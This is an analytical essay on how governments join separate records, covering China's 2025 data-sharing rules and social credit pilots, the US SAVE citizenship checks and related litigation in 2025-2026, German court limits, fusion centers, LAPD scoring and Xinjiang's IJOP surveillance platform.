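### New rules for sharing since 2025

The central government has kept trying to join its records. In its *全国一体化政务大数据体系建设指南* (2022), a guide to building a national government data system, the State Council General Office admitted that coordination was weak, sharing insufficient and standards inconsistent. In June 2025 the State Council (2025) published the Regulations on Sharing of Government Data (Decree No. 809), which took effect on 1 August. Guangming Daily's *Enabling Government Data to Be Truly Leveraged* (2025) describes them as the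 first national regulations to set a legal framework for such sharing.

The regulations address each problem the Ministry of Justice named. To counter agencies' unwillingness to share, they forbid conditions invented to block sharing, and set deadlines for answering requests and a procedure for settling disputes, according to Xinhua (2025), the state news agency. An agency that refuses a request must give a legal justification, according to China Policy, a research firm. To reduce the fear of blame, the regulations make the agency that receives data responsible for its security while using it. To deal with incompatible systems, they require existing platforms to join one national system and, in principle, forbid new platforms, according to Xinhua's *China unveils new regulations on government data sharing* (2025). Agencies may not collect information again if shared data would meet their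 needs.

The regulations also require higher levels of government to send data down when lower levels need it for their work. Local offices had often collected records, sent them upwards and then been unable to use the combined results. But the rules exempt state secrets and work secrets, so an agency could perhaps avoid sharing a file by classifying it. It is also unclear who would win a dispute between a city bureau and a powerful ministry.

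In June 2026 the National Data Administration, founded in 2023, issued a plan to build datasets in 19 sectors, including health care, public security and social credit. *Databases Centralized for AI Development* (Hoffman, 2026) highlights the plan's aim of making data "physically distributed but logically centralized". Records stay on separate servers, as in India's intelligence grid, but authorised users can find and use them through a shared catalogue and common rules. The plan's purpose, however, is to supply data for training AI models. A model can learn to read hospital scans, for example, without anyone being able to look up a particular patient.

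Hoffman expects the plan to improve social credit and policing as well, because both are on its list of sectors. She also notes that a 2021 law requires the state-supervised exchanges where such data is traded to supply it to the police and security services on demand. The forecast is reasonable, but the national platform for managing the datasets began a trial only in April 2026. The government first applied the "logically centralized" formula in 2015, to data sharing between departments. Officials are still pursuing it eleven years later, which suggests that the data islands are disappearing slowly.

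A language model can help a government join its files, but under this plan the government wants to join its files to get better models. If it succeeds, a later improvement in its AI may actually come from better access to data.

Companies are getting something closer to a single rating than citizens ever did. In March 2026 the State Council's general office published a plan for rating them (reproduced in translation in Backer 2026, *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status*). The NDRC will give companies an overall public credit rating, and regulators in each industry will add their own. Ratings will normally run from A to D, and a company with a D overall cannot get an A from its industry's regulator. Officials must update the ratings at least once a year, publish the rules and let companies appeal.

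The plan tells agencies to copy relevant data to the NDRC's sharing platform. But the platform may pass rating results on to other departments only "with the consent of the data-originating entities", so the agencies that supply the data keep some power to refuse, even though the plan is meant to unify ratings. The plan also gives regulators until the end of 2026 to find and remove local ratings that do not follow national industry rules, which centralises control over ratings as well as data.

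### Did split data keep the pilots weak?

Liu, one of the two researchers who studied Meritown, told The Wire China that most local systems failed because cities could not build a central store of records, and that many cities gave up when departments would not share their data. If this is right, most schemes failed for lack of access to data before law or public opinion could stop them.

Other researchers doubt that the cities were trying hard. Kostka calls the pilots an "almost" symbolic display for higher levels of government. Tsai, Wang and Lin (2021), in *Hobbling Big Brother*, interviewed 23 people in "City Z", an eastern city that the government had chosen as a model for social credit. They found that officials picked the goals with the least political risk. Rating businesses was fairly safe, and rating civil servants was riskier. Scoring the public was the riskiest, so the city did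 little of it. The 2014 outline did not clearly define credit. One official in another city told the researchers, "I really can't figure it out", and asked whether scholars could.

An official who fears dismissal for running a scheme badly has little reason to fight other departments for their data, so the missing records may have been a result of weak effort as well as a cause of failure. *The big data bureau*, also by Tsai, Wang and Lin and based on interviews from the same period, describes departments sharing records effectively during the pandemic. Cities seem to have found ways to share data when their leaders cared enough about the result.

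Rongcheng is a better test because it did join its records. It combined data from dozens of departments with reports from volunteers to score 738,000 residents on 391 indicators. Residents lost five points for jaywalking, ten for an extravagant wedding and fifty for spreading negative information on the messaging app WeChat. Chinese legal scholars objected that much of this behaviour was not illegal.

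In July 2019 the NDRC told local governments to use points only for rewards. In December 2020 the central government required penalties to have a basis in national law and limited blacklists to serious violations. Rongcheng then made its scheme voluntary and dropped the penalties for low scores. Nothing suggests that its departments had stopped sharing records or that its software had got worse. The scheme shrank because the central government, which answers to no voters, restricted what the city was allowed to do.

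Public opinion also mattered. During the pandemic, Hangzhou proposed scoring residents' health from 0 to 100, with deductions for drinking and smoking, but withdrew the idea after four days of protest. Some cities dropped sources of data before using them. Weihai left jaywalking and parking fees out of its score, and Suzhou never carried out its plan to penalise people for their conduct in video games.

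During the pandemic, officials also began recording new kinds of violations once they were permitted to. Shanghai introduced a blacklist for people who broke Covid rules and recorded 96 violations in less than a month. Wenzhou published a list of 186 people who had hidden their travel or medical history or refused to cooperate. These cities needed a new rule and someone to record names, but apparently didn't need a new link between databases or a better model.

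The company blacklists are stronger evidence that data split between agencies was what limited social credit. The central government wanted the blacklists shared, and agencies had signed agreements to share them, yet most records did not reach the central databases. Permission was partly the limit too, since agencies still had some power to refuse. But the missing records directly weakened joint punishment, which depends on one agency knowing whom another has punished.

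Two systems that worked better are consistent with this explanation. The Supreme People's Court runs the debtors' list alone, so it does not need to collect entries from dozens of agencies. China's market regulator joined several sets of records in 2018, when the government merged the agencies that held them, and has since developed a risk rating for companies. But both bodies also had a clearer purpose than the city pilots, and the regulator's rating raises fewer legal objections because the regulator uses it to decide whom to inspect rather than whom to punish. We therefore cannot tell how much of their success came from joined data.

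Joining all the records might not have improved the citizen scores much. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, says the planners expected people who obeyed the law in one area to obey it in others, but the areas turned out to be less closely linked than they had thought. Someone who skips bus fares may still repay a loan, so a city with perfect data on both could still have learned little by adding them together.

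For most cities, data may well have been the first limit, with permission close behind. Under the fixed-proportions formula, more data would have raised such a city's control only until it reached the limit on permission that Rongcheng met. None of these accounts cites weak AI as a cause. A better model could have digitised paper records and perhaps found patterns in them, but it could not have defined "credit" or made the central government accept fines for lawful behaviour.

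Permission may matter less in policing. MERICS found that China's security platforms, including IJOP in Xinjiang, advanced quickly and with far fewer restrictions than social credit. The party wanted this surveillance and few people could object to it, but the platforms, like social credit, still suffered from inconsistent standards and from separate records in regional systems that did not work together.

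## Legal barriers between agencies and the US data consolidation of 2025 and 2026

China's ministries have kept their records separate even though the central government wants them joined. In the United States, Congress deliberately kept federal records separate after a public debate in the 1960s about what a government might do with combined records. The Trump administration began joining many of them in 2025, and opponents challenged several of the new links in court. The court papers show in unusual detail how a government joins records, how long it takes and what obstacles it meets.

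### The National Data Center and the laws that followed

The people who proposed a National Data Center in the 1960s were mostly social scientists. They wanted to study tax, census and Social Security records together, but each agency kept its own files. Carl Kaysen, an economist who led a government task force that favoured the centre, told the Senate in 1967 that he expected it to use Social Security numbers.

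Researchers would have used a number to match each person's wages to the right pension, and anyone else with access could have used the same number to look that person up. Congress held hearings under titles such as "The Computer and Invasion of Privacy", and the government gave up the plan.

The Privacy Act followed in 1974, a few months after President Nixon resigned. Its supporters wanted to make it "legally impossible" for the government to put together a dossier on a citizen, according to a passage that the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quoted in its 2026 ruling on SAVE. Under the Act, an agency may not disclose a record about a person, even to another federal agency, unless the person consents or a listed exception applies.

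The most relevant exception is "routine use", which the Act defines as a use compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. Before adding a new routine use, the agency must publish a notice of what the record system contains, whom it covers and who will use it, and give the public 30 days to comment. It must also keep its records accurate enough to treat people fairly. If a fact could count against someone, the agency should get it directly from that person where practicable.

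These rules rely heavily on agencies to regulate themselves. Each agency drafts its own list of routine uses, and often nobody tests whether a new use is compatible with the original purpose unless someone sues.

By the 1980s agencies were regularly comparing their computer files, for example to find federal employees who were also claiming welfare. A 1988 amendment, the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act, requires agencies to sign a written agreement before such a match and to check a result independently before they cut off someone's benefit. Congress added that nothing in the amendment authorises a national data bank or a direct link between agencies' computer systems. This is weaker than a ban, because an agency can still argue that another law authorises the link, as the government did with SAVE.

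### Germany's separation of information

German law gives the separation of records a constitutional basis. In 1983 the Federal Constitutional Court stopped the government from using census answers to correct municipal population registers. Residents had to answer the census for statistical purposes, and a town could have used the same answers against them. German lawyers call the resulting principle the "informational separation of powers". Each office may hold the data its task requires, and passing that data to another office for a different purpose is a new intrusion that needs its own legal justification. In 2013 the court added that police and intelligence services may exchange data only in exceptional cases.

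The court applied this reasoning to software in February 2023. Police in the state of Hesse were using a platform from the American company Palantir to search several police databases together, and Hamburg had passed a law allowing something similar. The court held that even though the police had been entitled to collect the individual records, analysing them together was a further intrusion, because it could reveal new facts about a person and draw in people who had only been witnesses or victims.

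The ruling allows the police to do such analysis, but the justification they need depends on how much data they analyse, what kind it is and how powerful the method is. For the most intrusive analysis, there must be a sufficiently specific danger to something as important as a person's life or liberty. The court struck down Hamburg's law and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to rewrite its own. Hesse passed a narrower law, and its police kept the software.

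The German court thus regulates data and model capability together. A legislature can let the police run a simple search over many records or a powerful search over few, but it needs a much stronger reason to allow a powerful search over many. The US Privacy Act regulates who receives a record and for what purpose, but has no comparable rule about how powerful the analysis can be.

### The order against "information silos"

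On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14243, which attributed waste and fraud to "information silos". It directed agencies to give officials chosen by the administration access to all unclassified records and to withdraw internal rules that hindered sharing. It also called for "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and this one required agencies to act consistently with the law. But many refusals to share data had been based on an agency's own rules or habits. After the order, an official who wanted to refuse had to cite a statute.

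Since 1976, a strict confidentiality law has limited what the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) may disclose from tax records. Under one exception, the IRS can give a taxpayer's address to officials investigating certain crimes if they first supply the person's name and address. In April 2025, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) agreed to use this exception for immigration enforcement. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that arrests and deports people, then asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people. The IRS returned about 47,000, less than 4% of those requested.

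A federal judge in Washington halted the transfers in November 2025. In February 2026 the same judge found that the IRS had broken the law about 42,695 times by releasing addresses without making sure that ICE had supplied proper ones. In a separate case that month, an appeals court declined to block the agreement. At the end of February the agreement therefore remained in effect, but the judge's order still barred the agencies from making transfers the way they had been making them.

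In July 2025 the agency that oversees Medicaid agreed to let ICE search the details of about 79 million people. A group of states sued, and in August a federal judge in California barred immigration officials from using data about those states' residents. In December the judge relaxed the ban, allowing ICE to obtain basic details such as addresses, phone numbers, birth dates and immigration status from January 2026, but not medical records. This limit protects what patients tell their therapists, but it does much less for an immigrant whom ICE wants to arrest, because an arrest team mainly needs the address.

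### The dispute over a "master database"

Many people saw these transfers as parts of one project. In May 2025 The New York Times reported that the administration had expanded Palantir's work in several agencies, and that the company's software could make it easier to merge their data. Palantir denied that it was building a master database or enabling mass surveillance of Americans. It said it supplied software and its customers controlled their own data.

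Palantir's denial could be true and the critics' worry still justified, because a search system like India's lets a government query many databases without merging them. No evidence of a single file on every American emerged from the dispute.

The parties to the SAVE case had a similar disagreement. The groups that sued called SAVE a "master database of U.S. Citizens", according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). The government described it as a service that answers questions. SAVE leaves the Social Security file with the Social Security Administration (SSA) and sends queries to it. However, if a state sends only the last four digits of a voter's Social Security number and SSA finds a match, DHS gets the full number for its own records, so it accumulates some of the data as it searches.

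### How DHS rebuilt SAVE in 58 days

Congress ordered the creation of SAVE in 1986 so that benefit offices could check immigrants' status. For almost forty years it mainly searched DHS's own immigration records. According to *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, 2026), an office generally had to enter an immigration number, and could ask about only one person at a time. If Ruth Keller was born in the United States, she probably had no such number and SAVE had no record of her.

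On 25 March 2025, five days after the order on silos, Trump ordered DHS to give state and local election officials free access to systems for checking voters' citizenship, and SSA to make its databases available. The two agencies signed a letter agreement on 15 May, and DHS launched the new version of its citizenship-checking system on 22 May.

DHS made three changes to SAVE:

- It now covers people who are citizens by birth.
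- It can search SSA's master file, using all nine digits of a Social Security number or only the last four.
- An election office can upload a spreadsheet of voters and check them all at once.

Each change would have been much less useful without the others. The Social Security file added records of people born in the United States, and it let election officials search by Social Security number, since they rarely know a voter's immigration number. Without bulk searches, a state with millions of voters would have had to enter each voter separately.

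A check begins when an election office uploads names, birth dates and Social Security numbers. DHS sends them to SSA, whose system reports whether each of the three matches its records. It also returns a one-letter citizenship code, the place of birth and whether the person has died. If the code is A, meaning US citizen, the check ends.

If the code suggests that the person may not be a citizen and SAVE has an immigration number for them, it searches 16 more federal systems. If these do not settle the question, an analyst reviews the case and may look at paper files, according to Sauer's *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court*, the government's request to the Supreme Court. If SAVE has no immigration number, the automatic search stops and SAVE requests more information from the election office. Under the standard agreement, the office is to contact the voter for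 proof of citizenship.

None of this requires an advanced AI model. The program compares three fields and reads a code, and people handle the harder cases.

The citizenship code is the weak point because many immigrants get a Social Security number before they become citizens and do not have to tell SSA when their status changes. SSA warned DHS that its citizenship data was accurate for SSA's own programmes but might be out of date for other purposes. A naturalised citizen in Virginia, who is a member of the League of Women Voters, tried and failed to correct the record before the state's November 2025 elections.

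In internal privacy reviews from July and September 2025, DHS warned that inaccurate data "could cause incomplete or false results" and described the new system as "not in compliance" with the Privacy Act. DHS did not publish the required notice until 31 October, more than five months after the launch, and SSA followed on 12 November. Both agencies invited comments but put the modified system into effect without waiting for them.

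### What the searches found

According to government figures from September 2026 reported by NPR, SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, or about 0.044 per cent. Texas checked all 18 million of its voters and found 2,724 potential noncitizens, or 0.015 per cent.

Some of the people SAVE flagged were citizens, and the share confirmed as citizens varied widely by county. In Denton County, Texas, 12 of the 84 voters on the list proved their citizenship, according to The Texas Tribune. In Travis County, Texas, the state's Department of Public Safety had already verified the citizenship of 65 of the 97 people listed, according to The Washington Times (2026). In Maricopa County, Arizona, a review found that 52 of 60 suspected noncitizens who had voted were citizens (Cruce, 2026, *Arizona Proof of Citizenship Goes to the Supreme Court*).

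| County | People under suspicion | Found to be citizens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denton, Texas | 84 | 12 | 14% |
| Travis, Texas | 97 | 65 | 67% |
| Maricopa, Arizona | 60 | 52 | 87% |

These counts are not comparable. Denton's is a minimum because it includes only people who sent in proof of citizenship, and some who moved or ignored the letter may also be citizens. Travis County could use evidence that another agency already had. Maricopa's list covered only people who had voted and may not have come from SAVE alone.

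The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, published a broader study on 7 December 2026. Nissenbaum (2026), in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*, reports that SAVE wrongly identified at least one in five people as noncitizens across four jurisdictions with detailed data. This must mean one in five of the people it flagged, because it flags far fewer than 1% of voters. If the same proportion held nationally, at least 5,700 of the 28,635 would be citizens, but four jurisdictions are a weak basis for a national estimate.

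The study concluded that SAVE "performs poorly" as the only test of citizenship but is useful as a first screen. That seems fair, since local officials can feasibly check 2,724 people in Texas but not 18 million. The searches also helped to find some people who should not have been on the rolls. PolitiFact cites a Florida investigation of more than 835 people that identified 198 "likely noncitizens" who had registered or voted illegally, though the investigators also used driving-licence and other records.

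SAVE's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how many of the voters it flags are noncitizens, because noncitizens are so rare among the voters it checks. If all 28,635 flagged voters had been citizens, SAVE would still have correctly classified 99.95 per cent of the citizens it checked. Defenders of the system cite its overall accuracy, and Rosemary Jenks of the Immigration Accountability Project told The Washington Times that 98 per cent was a good rate for a government programme.

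The consequences for a citizen on the list depend on the state. Some states give voters a month to prove their eligibility, while others suspend the registration immediately, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Texas allows 30 days. It also said it would refer people who had voted to its attorney general for investigation if SAVE identified them as noncitizens.

Four naturalised citizens in Texas gave statements to the district court. Two had kept their voter registrations by sending in proof. The other two had lost theirs and were still off the roll at the time. The state had cancelled one of those two registrations without the voter's knowledge.

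### The government's case

Solicitor General D. John Sauer, who represents the government in the Supreme Court, first cited a 1996 law that requires the immigration authorities to answer when a state asks about someone's citizenship or immigration status for a lawful purpose. The old version of SAVE could not answer most of these requests, and five states had sued over it in 2024 and 2025. Sauer argued that the duty to answer implies permission to look in the Social Security file. The law's rules on sharing information also apply "notwithstanding" other laws, which Sauer took to override the Privacy Act and the confidentiality rule in the Social Security Act.

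Another argument was that SAVE does not remove anyone from a voter roll. It reports to a state whether the federal government can confirm that a person is a citizen, and the state decides what to do, so any harm to a voter would be the state's doing. According to Sauer, SAVE cannot damage a person's reputation because it never definitively identifies anyone as a noncitizen.

The government also stressed what the country would lose without the new system, which was processing more than a million requests a day, some from offices that check eligibility for benefits. States have a legal duty to keep their voter rolls accurate, and the old system gave them little help.

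The last of these points is the most persuasive, since before 2025 an election official with only a name and four digits could not practically check citizenship. The claim that states alone cause the harm is weaker. States run these searches intending to act on the results, and in July 2026 Trump publicly told them to remove ineligible voters "immediately". The district court's description of SAVE also lists "Lawful Permanent Resident" among its possible answers, from which a state can learn that the person is not a citizen.

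### From the June ruling to the Supreme Court's stay

The League of Women Voters and the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued in September 2025. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan at first refused to suspend the system, because the plaintiffs had not yet shown irreparable harm. She ruled in their favour on 22 June 2026. By then, states had searched their voter rolls and cancelled the registrations of some citizens.

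Sooknanan found that the new SAVE violated the Social Security Act's ban on disclosing Social Security numbers and related records. It also violated the Privacy Act, she found, because the agencies shared records without consent and started the system before the public could comment. She called the agencies' decisions arbitrary, partly because they had used data they knew to be unreliable. She set aside the whole modified system, and DHS switched it off.

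DHS had settled the lawsuit by Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio in November 2025 by promising to keep the Social Security and bulk searches. On 7 July 2026, a court in Florida ordered DHS to honour that settlement. DHS then restored some of the features for the four states and left them off for everyone else.

On 4 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one against suspending Sooknanan's ruling. The government's main argument, which it first raised after losing the case, was that the confidentiality rule covers only records obtained under laws passed since October 1990, whereas Social Security numbers are much older. The majority declined to excuse the delay and did not find the argument strong enough anyway. Judge Gregory Katsas dissented, writing that the new SAVE was probably lawful.

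On 25 September the Supreme Court sided with the government by six votes to three, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database* (2026). Federal law bars states from systematically removing voters in the 90 days before a federal election but allows them to look into individual cases. The majority reasoned that Sooknanan's order prevented the government from helping with these individual checks. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected in dissent that the majority had not considered the harm to voters whom SAVE might wrongly flag.

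The order did not settle whether the new SAVE is legal. The stay lasts until the appeals court decides the case and the Supreme Court deals with any further appeal, according to the U.S. Supreme Court docket for *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026).

### State citizenship lists and the midterm elections

The administration has also tried to use these records to make lists of citizens. On 31 March 2026 Trump ordered DHS to compile, with help from SSA, a list of the adult citizens living in each state and send it to that state's officials at least 60 days before each federal election. The federal government had never attempted a comprehensive list of citizens before this administration. States do not have to use the lists, but Trump's order also directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting officials who issue ballots to ineligible voters.

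A group of states won an injunction against the order, but the Supreme Court suspended the injunction on 24 August. The majority in *Trump v. California* (2026) held that the states could not yet sue, because nobody knew whether or how DHS would make the lists. It left open whether the lists would be lawful. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that the threat to the states was already real. She noted that the government had said a state's refusal to consider its list could, in some circumstances, be evidence of intent to break the law.

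DHS then missed its deadline. NPR's *The Trump administration still aims to make state citizenship lists* (2026) reports that, according to an internal memo of 8 June, state officials were to get an online portal by about the end of that month. The portal's web address briefly showed a page reading "Coming Soon". In early September government lawyers said they would give opponents 48 hours' notice before the launch, in place of the 4 September deadline. The Electronic Privacy Information Center asked a federal judge in Maryland to stop the project.

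Compiling a list of citizens is harder than checking an existing voter roll. A voter roll already has each person's name and current address, so SAVE only has to find a matching record. To compile a citizenship list, DHS must start with federal records and work out where each person lives now. People who have recently moved or changed their names are easy to miss, and a citizen missing from the list may not know the list exists.

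Federal agencies have also sought voter data from other sources. The Justice Department told states to hand over their voter rolls and, according to PolitiFact, sued about half of them for not fully complying. In August 2026, ICE published a request for companies that could compile public voter rolls and voting histories nationwide.

SAVE probably had little effect on the November midterms. News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026) reported at the end of September that the search for noncitizens had not led to large purges, and that election experts expected the Supreme Court's order to have little immediate effect. Errors continued to emerge in October, when Washington's secretary of state told federal prosecutors that "many" people on a Justice Department list of 400 alleged noncitizens were citizens, according to CBS News' *U.S. citizens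 included on Justice Department list of 400 alleged noncitizens* (2026).

The protection before elections may not last. The Supreme Court scheduled arguments for 8 December 2026 in a case from Arizona about whether the 90-day rule applies to noncitizens. If the court decides it does not, a state could upload its whole roll shortly before an election and cancel the registrations of people who do not reply in time.

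### What limited SAVE

Before May 2025, the lack of a link to Social Security records limited what states could do. DHS and SSA removed that limit in 58 days, using ordinary software and Social Security numbers, which Americans have had since 1936. Law and policy, not technical difficulty, had kept the two sets of records apart for decades. In a country that already has a common identifier, data may therefore remain separate mainly because nobody with enough power has ordered the agencies to join it.

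The events of summer 2026 are also consistent with legal permission being the limit. DHS had the records, software and staff, yet it switched the system off after the June ruling. It restored part of the system for four states when another court told it to, and no change in technology explains either step.

After the agencies linked their data, the main weakness was inaccurate old records. A better model could have fixed some of the errors. DHS has naturalisation records, but SAVE stops when it has no immigration number. A good matching program might find the right certificate from a name and birth date. It would not help people who became citizens as children when their parents naturalised, because DHS often has no separate record of them, according to NPR. In Travis County, the missing proof was in another government database, so linking that database too would have cleared 65 people without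 any AI.

Poor accuracy restrains a government only if its officials care about avoiding mistakes. Under a 30-day deadline, a state can cancel the registration of a citizen who misses the letter as easily as it can cancel a noncitizen's. Officials who wanted fewer naturalised citizens to vote might even find the outdated records useful, although no evidence in the case shows that any state used SAVE for this purpose.

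The small number of voters flagged is weak evidence that joined records give a state little power. Few noncitizens register to vote, so even a perfect system would find few. Searching the same records for a more common trait, such as being born abroad, would produce a far longer list.

The legal limit took effect, but slowly. The Privacy Act is supposed to give the public a chance to object before an agency uses records in a new way. Here, the notices came five months after the system launched and the ruling came thirteen months after, by which time states had run tens of millions of voters through it. The court could stop new searches, but DHS and the states already knew the results of the earlier ones.

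## Joint police platforms: US fusion centers and Xinjiang

SAVE joined federal records to answer one question about each voter. About twenty years earlier, American police had begun joining far more varied records in fusion centers, where federal, state and local agencies pool police and security information. Senate investigators reviewed roughly a year of fusion center reports and found none that had helped to stop a terrorist plot. Starting in 2016, police in Xinjiang, a region of western China that is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, built a joint system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). In one week of 2017, IJOP listed more than 24,000 people, and officials detained about two-thirds of them.

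### What fusion centers collect and who can search it

In April 2001 a state trooper in Oklahoma stopped Nawaf al-Hazmi for speeding, gave him a ticket and let him drive on. The CIA had known for a year that al-Hazmi, a member of al-Qaeda, had flown to Los Angeles, but it had not put him on a watchlist. That September he helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. Official inquiries blamed the attacks partly on agencies that had not shared what they knew, and states began opening fusion centers with money from the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security.

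State and local bodies own and run fusion centers, while federal agencies lend them staff and training, as the ACLU's *Senate Homeland Security Committee Misses the Mark* explains. Members share information with one another, the federal government and often companies. The information varies by state but usually includes arrest records, vehicle and driving-licence records, and reports of suspicious activity, such as a guard's note about a man photographing a dam.

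Police officers and analysts with approved accounts can search these records for their work. A federal regulation sets stricter rules for shared criminal intelligence systems that receive certain federal funds. Their operators may keep a file on someone only if they reasonably suspect that person of involvement in crime, may share it only with people who need it for a police task, and must review or delete it within five years. The regulation does not cover ordinary records such as vehicle registrations, and a suspicious activity report can enter the system on weaker grounds.

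### The 2012 Senate investigation

The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined the 610 draft reports that DHS staff at the centers wrote for other agencies between April 2009 and April 2010. Reviewers at DHS headquarters cancelled 188, often because they contained nothing useful or might have broken rules that protect Americans' privacy and free speech. Of the 386 unclassified reports that DHS published, 94 had some connection with terrorism, and more than a quarter of those seemed to duplicate a faster FBI process. The investigators could not identify any report that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped to disrupt an active plot.

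Some of the drafts were about lawful religious activity. Security Magazine's *Senate Report Investigates Costly DHS Fusion Centers* mentions one on a Muslim community group's list of recommended books, and others on Americans who had spoken at mosques or talked to Muslim groups about parenting. DHS could not say how much it had spent on the centers. Government estimates of federal spending ranged from under $300 million to $1.4 billion, and states and cities had contributed additional money.

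DHS replied that the investigation was outdated and inaccurate, and looked too narrowly at the information the programme produced while ignoring what local governments gained from working with federal intelligence officials. According to the ACLU, the subcommittee's parent committee also denounced the findings and credited the centers with a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases".

DHS has a point about the investigation's scope. The investigators read reports sent to Washington, so they would have missed help with local police work, such as finding an address for a detective. Terrorist plots are also rare, and a year of reports may have contained very few. But Congress had funded the centers largely to detect terrorism, so DHS concedes much of the criticism if it defends them by citing their help with ordinary crime.

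There are now about 80 fusion centers, and most deal with crime and emergencies of every kind as well as terrorism. They also watch protests. Police files that hackers stole and activists published in 2020 included fusion center bulletins about Black Lives Matter demonstrations.

### Joined records in Los Angeles

*Big Data Surveillance* (Brayne 2017) describes in more detail how police use joined records. Sociologist Sarah Brayne spent two and a half years with the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD), interviewed or observed 75 people, rode in patrol cars and visited Southern California's fusion center. The center works with the FBI, the CIA, DHS and ICE. It began using Palantir's software in 2009, and the LAPD followed in 2011.

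Before Palantir, an officer had to search separate systems for criminal records, number plates and traffic tickets. The new software searched them together and drew a web of the relatives, phones, cars and addresses connected to a person. It also brought in records collected for purposes other than policing, such as foreclosures. Staff used data from toll passes and utility bills too, and said they were working on adding call records from pizza chains. A person who had never met a police officer could appear in the web because they were related to someone or shared a car with them.

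One murder inquiry shows how police could combine number-plate readings, vehicle ownership records and a gang database. Someone had left a body at a remote spot near a tourist attraction, where a camera recorded number plates. The police searched for cars that had passed at about the right time and found three, from Utah, New Mexico and Compton, a city near Los Angeles. A sergeant told Brayne that they guessed the Compton car was the most likely to be involved, looked up its owner and found the name in the gang database. The owner's gang was at war with the victim's. The police used this to get a search warrant from a judge, examined the car and arrested the suspect.

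The department also ranked people it thought likely to commit violent crimes. In one poor, high-crime division, a programme called Operation LASER gave points as follows:

- five points each for a violent criminal history, a known gang affiliation, an earlier arrest with a handgun, and being on parole or probation
- one point for every contact with the police

A man on parole with a violent record would start with ten points. If officers stopped him once for jaywalking and once for not signalling a turn, he would have twelve, and the higher score would give other officers a reason to stop him again. Brayne points out this feedback loop, which doesn't depend on advanced software, since anyone could add up the points on paper. Someone with no record whom the police had stopped six times would also score higher than someone whose only entry was a handgun arrest.

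A high score was not legal grounds for a stop or an arrest. Officers needed another reason, which could be a trivial traffic offence, or they could ask the person to talk voluntarily. One officer told Brayne that if the police could assign an officer to follow each person on the list, they would probably catch them committing another crime. Budget cuts left too few officers to do this, so undercover units watched some of the highest scorers and patrols received bulletins about the rest.

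LAPD officers resisted surveillance too. Every patrol car had a device that could report its location every five seconds, but the department left the devices off because the police union objected. The department ended LASER in 2019 after its inspector general found that divisions had chosen and tracked people inconsistently.

Brayne chose the LAPD because it was ahead of other forces in using data, so a typical American police department was probably doing less. She did not measure whether the software led to more arrests or less crime. Her evidence shows that police could combine many records and still have to decide what to do about the people they found, with limited staff and some legal restraint.

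### From a petrol station to a front door in Xinjiang

Police and other officials in Xinjiang use a phone app to send information to IJOP and receive instructions from it. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes what Human Rights Watch learned by reverse-engineering a November 2017 copy of the app with the help of a Berlin security company. The researchers had no password and did not connect to the central system, so they could see what the app asked officials to do but not everything that happened on the servers.

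Suppose a farmer near Kashgar named Yusup borrows his brother's van. Officials have already visited his house and entered his height, blood type, electricity meter number and other details in the app, which files them under his national identity number. Since July 2016, petrol stations in Xinjiang have had to read each vehicle's number plate and make the driver swipe an identity card. When Yusup fills the tank, the station records his identity number alongside his brother's number plate.

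IJOP checks whether the person buying fuel is the vehicle's registered owner. If not, it sends an officer what the app calls an investigative mission, with details of the person and the vehicle. The officer finds the person, asks about the vehicle and picks an explanation from a menu that includes borrowing, buying and renting. The officer then records whether the person seems suspicious and whether the police should investigate further.

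Some checkpoints also recognise people by their identity card or face, and some have gates that secretly read their phones' identifying numbers. If the system finds a match, it can direct the officer to collect information from the person, hold them for questioning or arrest them at once. The app may also prompt the officer to search the person's phone. It lists 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, Viber and Skype.

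Similar rules cover much of daily life. An officer may have to visit someone whose phone has dropped off the network, who has used an unusual amount of electricity or who has stayed abroad too long. Their relatives can also come under suspicion, as can the relatives of someone who has only opened a new phone account. The app lists 36 types of people for special attention, such as those who seldom use their front door and those who collect money for mosques "with enthusiasm".

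Human Rights Watch describes much of this as simple conditional statements ("if a, then b"). For Yusup's van, the program has to check whether two identity numbers match. The difficult part was making petrol stations record the driver's number and getting the result to a nearby officer. Detecting unusual electricity use is slightly harder because it requires a baseline for normal use, but a fixed limit for each household would be enough.

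Former residents describe what happened after these checks. Police found WhatsApp on the phone of a man who travelled between Xinjiang and another country. He explained that phones in the other country came with it installed, and his wife sent a receipt for the phone, but the authorities still took him to a political education camp. Another man, Alim, could go where he liked for a week after the police released him from detention. Then an alarm went off as he entered a shopping centre. Officers told him that they updated the list every day and that he should avoid public places, so he mostly stayed at home.

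Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) adds evidence from a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees in Xinjiang's Aksu prefecture. IJOP had flagged one woman on the list for links to a sensitive country because she had received four calls from a foreign number. Researchers called the number and reached her sister.

### One week in June 2017

The China Cables, a set of Chinese government papers that reporters published in 2019, include several short bulletins about IJOP. China's embassy in London called the papers a fabrication, but specialists who examined them considered them genuine. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) covers 19 to 25 June in southern Xinjiang, where roughly ten million people lived. That week, IJOP sent local officials the names of 24,412 people labeled suspicious, or about one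 resident in 400.

| What officials did | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent them to "education and training", the official term for the camps | 15,683 | 64% |
| Detained them on criminal grounds | 706 | 3% |
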